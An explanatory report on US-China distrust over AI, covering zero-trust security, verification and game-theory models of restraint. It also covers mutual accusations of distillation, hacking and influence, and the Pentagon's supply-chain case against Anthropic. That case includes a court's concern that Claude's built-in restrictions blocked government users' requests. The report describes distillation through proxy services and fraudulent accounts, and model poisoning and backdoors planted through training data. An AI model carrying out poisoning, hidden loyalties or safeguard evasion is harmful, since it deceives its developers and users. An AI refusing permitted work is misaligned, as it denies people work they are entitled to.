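# Zero trust between great powers and the verification of AI development

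## AI programmes, zero trust and verification: the basic terms

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each plans as if the other may steal, disrupt or corrupt its AI work. Some commentators call this "zero trust", a phrase that computer-security specialists had already been using for more than a decade. Verification means procedures that give one party evidence that another is keeping to an agreed rule, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a new AI model. Governments have long used such procedures for nuclear weapons. How far they could be applied to AI depends on what there is to inspect and on how much each country's AI already relies on equipment, software and people from the other.

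### What an AI programme consists of

An AI programme is everything a state and its companies use to develop advanced AI: chips, data centres, power, data, software, staff and the models.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training is the long calculation that sets them. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, do most of this work. Specialists use "compute" to mean both processing capacity and the number of calculations a task takes. The supply chain for the best GPUs depends on a handful of firms outside China. According to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which the US Congress created in 2000, two American companies and Germany's Siemens control 85 percent of the market for chip-design software. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker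 of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips that the American company Nvidia designs.

This leaves China exposed. In November 2026 the same commission reported that chips from China's Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind American ones, and that Chinese firms have been using Nvidia chips remotely in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, then stopped shipping them (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). Whether China could safely rely on those chips is disputed.

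American data centres' exposure to Chinese parts lies mostly in electrical equipment. A data centre houses thousands of chips along with servers and networking gear, and it needs transformers, switchgear and batteries to power them. The United States now gets most of its finished computing hardware from outside China, according to *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a paper from the Coalition for Prosperous America, a trade lobby. But Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 percent of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026). For some kinds of transformer and switchgear, China's share is nearer 30 percent, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Dependence varies so much between components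 that a single percentage for "Chinese parts" means little. Elon Musk's company xAI appears to have relied on Chinese-made transformers even for Colossus, a supercomputer that the US military uses, according to Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*.

Besides chips and power, developers need data such as text, images, audio and video. Training usually begins with a broad stage on very large datasets and ends with refinements that make the model more useful and reliable. This produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the chips and electricity or doing the months of work behind it.

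Most Chinese laboratories give their weights away. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing models. American companies use Chinese models too. After a seven-month joint investigation with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that such use is already widespread and that much of it is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. The worry is about any behaviour the developer trained into the model before releasing it, since a company that runs the model on its own machines need not give the developer any connection to them.

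Staff are the hardest part to sort by country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2019 and found 87 still doing research there in 2025. Researchers also move the other way. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, studied the researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 80 who had held a US affiliation at some point in their careers were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China.

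### Zero trust in computer security

A company network has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since contractors, remote staff and outside equipment already connect to it. Companies traditionally defended the network's perimeter with a firewall, but anyone who got past it could move around more or less freely. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), written for the research firm Forrester, cites an old industry saying that a network should be like a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle, and argues that the soft middle had become the weakness.

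One of Kindervag's cases shows why. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the big American credit bureaus, and the job gave him the passwords of the bureaus' clients. He left in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed went on downloading credit reports for his accomplices until 2002. The US government estimated that the group stole about 30,000 identities. Ford's credit company, a customer of the bureaus, noticed the problem when it looked at its bills, but the bureaus never did. No firewall would have helped, because every request came with a valid password.

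Kindervag's remedy was to treat all traffic as hostile until it has been checked, give each user the least access the job requires, and inspect and log everything. According to Balaouras in *Zero Trust security*, Forrester dates the name "zero trust" to 2009. The idea is older, as a group called the Jericho Forum was already arguing in 2004 against trusting a device just because of where it sits on a network.

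*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, gave the doctrine its standard form. It starts from the assumption that an attacker is already on the network. When an employee asks to open a database, a component called the policy decision point checks who is asking and from which device. It may also consider whether the device's software is up to date, the time and place of the request, and whether the employee has been behaving unusually. If it approves the request, a second component, the policy enforcement point, opens a connection with the fewest privileges the task needs, monitors it and eventually closes it. The approval covers only that session and that database, so opening another database takes a new decision. The system can also demand a fresh check during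 the session if something changes.

Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass through one security checkpoint and are then all trusted equally as they move around near the gates. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, to shrink the area where trust goes unexamined.

They say the scheme can reduce a network owner's uncertainty about who is doing what, but cannot eliminate it. They also limit it to an organisation and its partners, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. That limit matters a lot when "zero trust" is applied to international politics. A company owns its checkpoints and can turn away anyone who refuses to pass through them, but no authority has that power over the United States and China.

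### Zero trust between states

The political use of "zero trust" is looser. Around the Munich Security Conference of February 2026, the political analyst Ian Bremmer described the AI relationship between the United States and China as one of "literally zero trust", with no governance framework and no coordination (GZERO Media, 2026). The two governments do, however, hold talks on AI. In the same month, Capri (2026) wrote of a worsening "trust deficit" in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* and blamed much of it on the technology race.

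Bremmer uses "zero trust" to describe a relationship that has broken down. In computer security, the term describes a way to keep dealing with people one does not trust, by checking them before giving them access. The two meanings are easy to confuse, which matters because the first suggests cutting ties and the second suggests inspection.

An article from Australia's Lowy Institute illustrates the difference with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Australia shut out of its 5G network. It argues that banning one country's supplier can distract from the need for broad defences, and that zero trust in all actors is the sounder policy, since the United States, Russia and many others also carry out cyberattacks. Huawei had opened its equipment and source code to scrutiny in several countries and offered Australia a testing centre, which Australia declined. The article calls Huawei's offer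 an engineering answer to a geopolitical problem. The same objection applies to every technical scheme for checking a rival, because a government may distrust the supplier's state too deeply for any test of the product to reassure it.

Between states, zero trust means planning as if the rival will exploit any access it has. A government can plan this way even if it thinks sabotage is unlikely, by refusing to depend on a part that would make sabotage possible.

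### Sabotage, espionage, denial and interference

Espionage is taking secrets without damaging their source. For example, a spy might copy the weights of an unreleased model, and the owner may never notice because the original file stays in place. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a borderline case. The technique is common, and developers sell access to those outputs. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, claim Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to distil their models on a large scale.

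Sabotage is a deliberate act, hidden or open, that damages, delays or corrupts a rival's AI programme. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the security consultancy Gladstone AI gives the example of an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The public version of the report omits the method, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, so outsiders cannot test the estimate.

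Denial means openly withholding inputs. American export controls on advanced chips are the best-known case. Beijing has proposed comparable rules to restrict exports of its most capable AI models, according to a November 2026 entry on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research* page.

Interference is the general term for all of these, and it also includes covert influence aimed at an AI programme. American industry groups allege that China-linked social media accounts have been stirring up opposition to new data centres, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an OpenAI report that makes a similar allegation and a 2022 case in which covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to oppose rare-earth processing plants. The 2022 case makes the allegation plausible but does not show how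 much of the opposition to data centres such accounts have caused. Americans also worry about jobs and energy costs, and the industry has an obvious interest in blaming foreign influence instead.

These categories are hard to apply in practice because the victim usually sees the effect before the cause. Gladstone AI predicted that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers would "lengthen mysteriously" if China believed that the United States was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a deliberate slowdown would be sabotage, while an announced export ban would be denial. But electrical equipment is scarce anyway, so a late transformer is weak evidence of sabotage. Tom's Hardware links the shortage to the delay or cancellation of half of the planned American data-centre projects.

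### Verification, prover and verifier

Verification is narrower than intelligence-gathering because it checks only whether a party is following a rule it has accepted. The prover is the party being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched Soviet crews destroy their missiles, which made the Soviet Union the prover and the United States the verifier. At American sites the roles were reversed. Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" at the signing. Kindervag, who drew a lesson for network security from the episode, argued that the treaty succeeded through verification alone.

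The question is whether governments that assume the worst of each other can still check each other's AI development. Calculations are harder to count than missiles, and the same GPUs can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. A verifier who looks closely enough to tell the difference may also learn things that the prover has good reason to hide, such as the model's weights, the training data or the weak points of the building. Under zero trust, a term from network security, each government would have to admit inspectors it presumes to be attackers and give them only as much access as the check requires.

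## How distrust between states feeds itself

A government that expects its rival to exploit any opening has to protect itself, for example by banning a supplier or keeping data at home. If the rival concludes from this that the government means it harm, it will take precautions too, which will look to the first government like proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists have studied this loop since the Cold War, and their models give a rough idea of how much trust is needed to break it.

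### Mistrust, hostility and zero trust

Mistrust is a matter of degree. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation". Kydd models that belief as a probability. A government might see a 30 percent chance that its rival will keep a promise, then raise its estimate to 50 percent after the rival has kept several smaller ones.

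A government that plans on zero trust makes the same preparations whether it puts the chance of interference by a rival at 5 percent or 95 percent. Years of good behaviour don't change those preparations, because a rival that meant harm might also behave well while it waited for a better opportunity.

Hostility is about what the rival wants. In Kydd's models, a hostile state would rather exploit a cooperative partner than cooperate with it, while a benign state would rather cooperate.

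A security dilemma can arise even when no state is hostile. In an influential 1978 article, Robert Jervis described how the steps one state takes to defend itself can frighten another into doing the same, until both are less safe. Charles Glaser argued in 1997 that this need not end in conflict, and that the danger is greatest when governments have little confidence that cooperation could work. Zero trust makes the dilemma harder to escape because governments stop acting on reassuring information.

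The computing doctrine of zero trust grants access after checks, but governments tend to withdraw access from whole categories of supplier. *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of the Clean Network, a programme the US State Department launched in 2020 to keep Chinese carriers, apps, cloud services and undersea cables away from Americans' data. It excluded companies because of their ties to China, so they could not have gained access by passing a technical test. Ian Bremmer's phrase "literally zero trust" uses the term in this political sense. According to GZERO Media's summary, Bremmer saw "only escalation and acceleration" between the US and China on AI, and found China's absence from the main discussions at Munich telling.

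### The argument for assuming the worst

A state that adopts zero trust reasons roughly that its rival could interfere with its AI programme, that it would probably not notice the interference, and that trusting the rival wrongly would do enormous harm. It concludes that it should plan as if the rival will interfere.

A rival could interfere with a country's digital systems, but so could an ally's intelligence service or a domestic contractor. Wang points out that digital systems have so many layers that every driver and cloud service is a possible way in. The files that Edward Snowden leaked showed the US National Security Agency collecting private data on Americans as well as foreigners. A government therefore cannot decide whom to shut out based on capability alone, and needs some view of a country's intentions to single it out.

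Covert operations are hard to detect, but investigators do uncover some of them. Robert Mueller's inquiry traced the 2016 theft of data from the Democratic National Committee to Russian intelligence, and in 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing commercial data. These cases came to light after the damage, and they are weak evidence of how much goes unnoticed. Still, the difference between difficult and impossible detection matters a lot. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival has tampered with its equipment, and runs a test that would catch tampering nine times in ten. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If the government believes that no test could catch the tampering, the chance stays at 50 percent however many tests it runs, and the suspicion becomes impossible to disprove.

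Misplaced trust could also be very harmful. But the argument leaves out the downsides of worst-case planning, which vary a great deal. Buying a transformer from another country may mean paying more and waiting longer. Refusing any limit on AI development may lead to a race that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument because it relies on inferring what a rival will do from what it could do. Offensive realists, who hold that the lack of a world government compels states to compete for power, accept this inference. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) summarises their position as the view that states must behave as if they were certain of others' hostility, however unlikely an attack may be. Critics reply that this cannot be rational. If a benign state is more likely than a hostile one to take a certain action,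 then seeing a rival take it is evidence that the rival is benign, and a rational government would use that evidence.

It is hard to keep treating a rival as if it were hostile without coming to believe that it is. Wang cites research on the human tendency to see threatening behaviour as intentional. An official who has spent years preparing for sabotage will probably read a late shipment as sabotage, while the rival sees only the preparations.

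### How much trust restraint requires

Kydd's approach gives a way to calculate how much trust is enough. Suppose two states have agreed to limit the training of new AI models. Each must choose between keeping to the limit (restraint) and secretly breaking it (racing). The payoffs below, invented for illustration, are for a benign state, which likes mutual restraint best and fears being left behind.

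| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | −4 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is trustworthy, meaning that it will restrain itself. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A government that is 80 percent sure its rival will restrain itself therefore does better on average by racing, even though both states would be better off if neither raced.

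The threshold is so high because one mistake is much worse than the other. A state that restrains itself against a racer loses 5 points compared with racing, while a state that races against a trustworthy rival loses only 1 compared with restraint. If being left behind were ten times as bad, at −40, the threshold would rise to about 0.98, which is still below 1. Under this model, a state is justified in ignoring the probability altogether only if the loss is infinite, or if no evidence could ever push *p* high enough.

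Fear on the other side makes restraint less likely, because even a benign rival has to decide whether to trust the government it faces. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that its rival is benign, but thinks a benign rival is only 80 percent likely to trust it enough to hold back. The chance that the rival holds back is then 72 percent. If that is too low for the government to risk holding back itself, it races, which gives its rival less reason to trust it next time.

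Verification reduces the harm from misplaced trust, so a state needs less trust to restrain itself. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching cheating in time, and a state that catches its rival ends up with 0 instead of −4. A state that restrains itself while its rival races now does 1.4 points worse on average than if it had raced, down from 5, and the threshold falls to about 0.58. Perfect detection would lower it only to 0.5, because a state that starts racing after it discovers cheating is still worse off than one that raced from the start. If the warning came early enough for the state to catch up completely, for a payoff of 1, the threshold at 90 percent detection would be one third. If detection were also perfect, any trust above zero would be enough. The Israeli politician Ehud Barak took a similar view of a negotiating partner. E-International Relations quotes him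 as saying, "The real question is not whether we trust him." Barak cared about whether a deal existed that would leave both sides better off.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest rival 10 percent of the time, and each accusation set off a race, the figure would rise from 0.58 back up to 0.67.

The example makes strong assumptions. The government faces a single decision with two options, knows its payoffs, and wants the best average result. Inspections don't affect the rival's choice, although in practice a state that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat, which would raise *p*. The example also gives inspection no drawbacks, whereas real inspectors may learn secrets that the other side wants to keep. The exact figures therefore matter less than the direction in which each change moves them.

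### Starting small

A government below the threshold could try to raise its estimate of the rival before the big decision. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that costly signals make this possible, provided trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's largely unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s are a good example. A Soviet leader bent on expansion would not have taken them, and they eventually convinced even very suspicious Western observers.

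In Yoder and Haynes's version of the model, the two states meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can vary. If the stakes are too low, a hostile state will cooperate to set up a bigger betrayal later, and if they are too high, a benign state will not dare to cooperate. Offensive realists call this a "Goldilocks problem" and think the right conditions almost never arise. Kydd answers that a suitable range of stakes always exists, however little the states trust each other.

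Under the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use to explain the model, a state that believes there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is benign needs first-round stakes between 40 and 67 percent of the second-round stakes. At a 10 percent chance, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent. The range never disappears, but a government unsure of its rival's payoffs could easily miss it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As it predicts, benign players identified one another best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust reduced their cooperation more than Kydd's theory predicts. Players remained quite uncertain even after the most credible signals. Heads of government have advisers and far more to lose than laboratory subjects, but the results suggest that people can keep assuming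 the worst despite evidence that ought to make them less suspicious. Offensive realism may therefore describe how people behave even if it is poor advice.

### The US-China spiral since Snowden

Wang, of the China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing, thinks something like this has happened between the United States and China. The article is mainly about data, but the mechanism also applies to AI.

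The theory starts with subversion, meaning hostile action inside another state that aims to weaken it or change its policy. Extensive espionage can raise fears of subversion by showing what a rival can do. Wang argues that cross-border data flows make subversion easy. A foreign government can spread propaganda, break into computer systems, or use stolen personal data to find officials it might bribe or pressure. Attack therefore looks easier than defence, and security dilemmas are worst when it does. If one state tightens control over its technology companies, a second may fear that those companies' data will now serve the first state's purposes. If the second state then cuts commercial ties, the first takes this as a sign of hostility.

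Wang traces this sequence from the Snowden leaks of 2013. Chinese leaders already feared that Western ideas would undermine Communist Party rule, and the leaks confirmed that Washington was exploiting global data flows. In 2014 China's leaders put internet policy under a single central body. A 2016 law required operators of critical infrastructure to store important data in China, and the state began to seek small stakes with board seats in technology companies.

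Americans became more worried too, first after hackers stole the personal data of millions of federal employees in 2014 and 2015, and then after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. By 2018, officials in the first Trump administration believed China could put far more resources into election meddling than Russia had. Vice President Mike Pence cited China's surveillance of its own people as evidence of its ambitions abroad. The United States restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei in May 2019 and launched the Clean Network in 2020. The Biden administration then worked with allies to tighten technology controls. Xi Jinping called all this "containment, blockade, and suppression", and China worked to build digital and payment systems independent of the United States.

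American officials learned from Russia's example what an online influence campaign could do, and then applied that lesson to China. They had separate reasons to worry about China, but to the extent that the Russian case changed their minds, they were inferring China's intentions from Russia's conduct.

Many experts on US-China relations explain the technology rivalry more simply, as one part of a zero-sum contest in which China wants to displace the United States as the leading power. Wang objects that this overlooks how much of China's policy was about protecting the regime at home. It also doesn't explain the timing. When Google announced its withdrawal from mainland China in 2010, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called for dialogue, and the Obama administration did not try to cut technology ties. Wang's best evidence comes from the period after the 2014 indictments. China did not break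 off relations in retaliation, and in September 2015 the two governments reached an agreement on conduct in cyberspace, and Chinese cyberattacks fell sharply. It is hard to see why Beijing would have held back if rivalry had been inevitable.

The agreement looks rather like a successful first round in Kydd's model, although detected attacks could also have fallen because the attackers were hiding better.

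The rest of the case is less conclusive. The American turn came with a new president and a trade conflict, so fear of subversion was not the only thing that changed. Wang infers Beijing's motives largely from official speeches and policies, and governments generally present their own policies as defensive. Wang also concedes that China will probably go on exploiting the open internet for economic and intelligence advantage while it restricts access to its own data. A state that fears subversion at home can still act opportunistically abroad. Wang is right that one country's use of data leaves it available to others, but advanced chips are in limited supply, and a chip in one country's data centre is unavailable to the other.

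### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon applied similar reasoning to an American company. It had included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract the year before, but Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to allow "all lawful uses", according to the judgment quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said in court that the government usually reserves this label for firms from adversary countries.

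On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. The case depended on a 2018 law that covers the risk of anyone sabotaging a product or "otherwise" manipulating it to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority held that motive was irrelevant and that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association. CCIA considers the ruling a troubling precedent for contractors.

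In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority had more to go on than capability alone. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that models could cause operations to fail by "shutting down unexpectedly".

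A military planner could reasonably worry about this even if the supplier means well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same point about the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But a test based on influence alone would also cover whichever company replaced Anthropic, because every company that trains a model shapes what the model will and will not do. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a certain manipulator, not just a possible one, as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. She read the law as targeting deliberate subversion by deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words indicate different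 threats.

The ruling may not last. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California had called the government's record "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

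A domestic supplier differs from a rival state in ways that matter for zero trust. Anthropic wrote its restrictions into a contract, so the Pentagon knew about them and could negotiate or buy from someone else, but no contract would disclose a hidden function in a foreign chip. Anthropic also has strong reasons to keep American customers (it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business), whereas a rival state might gain from disabling an American system in a crisis. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, judges could demand the government's evidence and rule on it, but Washington and Beijing have no court that could settle their disputes this way.

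## What Washington and Beijing suspect each other of

No court can test what the American and Chinese governments allege about each other, so their accusations rest on whatever evidence the accuser chooses to publish, from a jury's verdict to remarks by unnamed officials. Many date from September 2026, in the weeks before Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States.

### What Americans suspect

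The most detailed accusation concerns distillation. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since late 2024. Hopes for a deal on AI at the summit began to fade that day, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an Economist report republished by Hindustan Times.

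The agencies say companies send their requests through "transfer stations", proxy services that hide where a request comes from, and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. Some requests are designed to extract a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step working that comes before its answer. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about all this, which is a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar accusation in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

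Some of the agencies' details don't fit together. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out until that August or later. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems make the lists a poor guide to what each company took, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

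Two days later, Anthropic gave its own figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, through over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had passed its customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were reading Claude's answers. A Chinese report, 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), gives Anthropic's counts as over 23 million exchanges through 5,380 accounts for Moonshot and over 12.1 million in 14 days for DeepSeek.

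Anthropic can see this traffic directly, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders don't have its logs. According to The Economist, Anthropic also claims that some of the people whose requests reached Claude worked for China's armed forces and defence companies, and had typed in sensitive surveillance data and weapons plans. If this is true, it should worry Beijing too, because Chinese companies passed Chinese military secrets to an American company.

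China's commerce ministry replied to the agencies on 9 September. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice worldwide, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States punished Chinese companies. It mostly defended distillation and did not address the fraudulent accounts.

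The evidence for ordinary theft is better, though there is less of it. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had taken thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, argues that many such campaigns must be under way. It notes that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American companies earned their first degrees in China, and that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. These facts show that Beijing could pressure many people, but not how many of them have stolen anything.

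American fears of sabotage come more from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state in May 2023. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because the targets did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis. This is a reasonable inference, but the technical evidence shows only how the hackers got in and stayed in.

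Beijing denied involvement, and a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. The Wall Street Journal later reported that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as a tacit admission. The group's known targets did not include AI laboratories, but they did include power grids and water systems, which data centres depend on. The FBI and NSA warned of another group in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (August 2026).

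The evidence of covert influence is weaker. On 27 August 2026, Elon Musk's social network X said it had found a suspected Chinese network of 200,000 fake accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. The posts complained about electricity bills and included cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026). X published screenshots but no account names. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no likes, replies or other engagement. Linvill called the episode a "non-story", according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026).

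Somebody did try to influence the debate, and in June OpenAI had described two China-linked networks that used ChatGPT for similar purposes and also failed to attract an audience. But posts that nobody read in January cannot explain why American opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose 12 percentage points between the spring and August, when it reached 61 percent in a survey that Walker cites.

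American officials also allege that China sends spies to unofficial dialogues, where academics and retired officials from both countries discuss AI. The Economist reports this without naming an official or a case. The allegation is plausible, since intelligence services have long taken an interest in such meetings. But the suspicion undermines trust in one of the few channels the two countries have, and participants say the talks build understanding and help prepare for official ones.

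Mahmood makes the fullest case that China will move on to sabotage. Mahmood's main worry is model poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. The brief cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters, and Mahmood warns that China could give an American model a secret loyalty to Beijing. The brief also mentions deleting saved copies of a model during training and knocking data centres offline. But Mahmood says only that China "may soon" do such things. The brief's one example of somebody poisoning a leading developer's model is a Western researcher who planted a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 by putting text on the open internet.

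### What the Chinese government suspects

Beijing's closest counterpart to the Volt Typhoon accusation concerns the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time. Power grids, telephone networks and financial exchanges need precise clocks. On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had been attacking the centre since March 2022. The ministry says the NSA first exploited the messaging service of a foreign brand of mobile phone to steal data from employees' phones, then used stolen passwords in 2023 to enter the centre's computers. It says that between August 2023 and June 2024 the NSA used 42 hacking tools against the centre's internal network and tried to reach the ground-based system that distributes high-precision time.

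China's national computer emergency team published a technical account of the tools. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the operation, and the American embassy responded by calling China the most active cyber threat to American networks. The alleged theft of data is espionage. The alleged attempt on the timing system could have been preparation for sabotage, but the ministry did not claim that the Americans had damaged anything. American agencies drew the same inference about purpose from Volt Typhoon. They reasoned that someone who breaks into a system that matters mainly because of the harm its failure would cause probably wants to be able to make it fail. A government that accepts this reasoning about intrusions into its own systems has little ground to dismiss it when accused of a similar intrusion.

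The time-centre case was one of several. In September 2022 Chinese investigators accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, and in April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA operatives whom they blamed for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. Snowden's leaks had already shown that the agency carried out operations of this kind, so Chinese officials can easily believe in new ones. Outsiders have less evidence to judge by, because in these cases, as in most American accusations, the investigators belong to the accusing state or work closely with it.

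In another case, in January 2025, the target was the AI company DeepSeek. As its R1 model was making it famous, the company restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media quoted a security firm that had traced attacks to internet addresses in the United States. Those addresses don't identify the attackers, since criminals routinely send traffic through hijacked machines in other countries. The attacks disrupted a public service, and DeepSeek reported no damage to its training.

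The accusation that matters most to China's AI companies concerns American export controls. The United States publishes these controls, so the two sides disagree only about their purpose. American officials have said since the first sweeping chip rules of October 2022 that they want to keep advanced computing away from China's military. Weeks before those rules, however, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, which is a much broader aim. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that American policy has gradually recast AI from a general-purpose technology into a national security priority. According to Xiao, many people in China believe the talk of security conceals an intention to contain their country's development.

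Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, added two suspicions in an essay on 13 September 2026. He wrote that "hostile forces" were using AI-generated content to spread political rumours, and that "certain countries" could now mass-produce cyber weapons with American AI models. His point about cyber weapons, like the American warnings about poisoned models, concerns what the other side could do. In The Economist's account, Chen does not mention AI talks with the United States, though he promises to deepen international cooperation, especially with developing countries.

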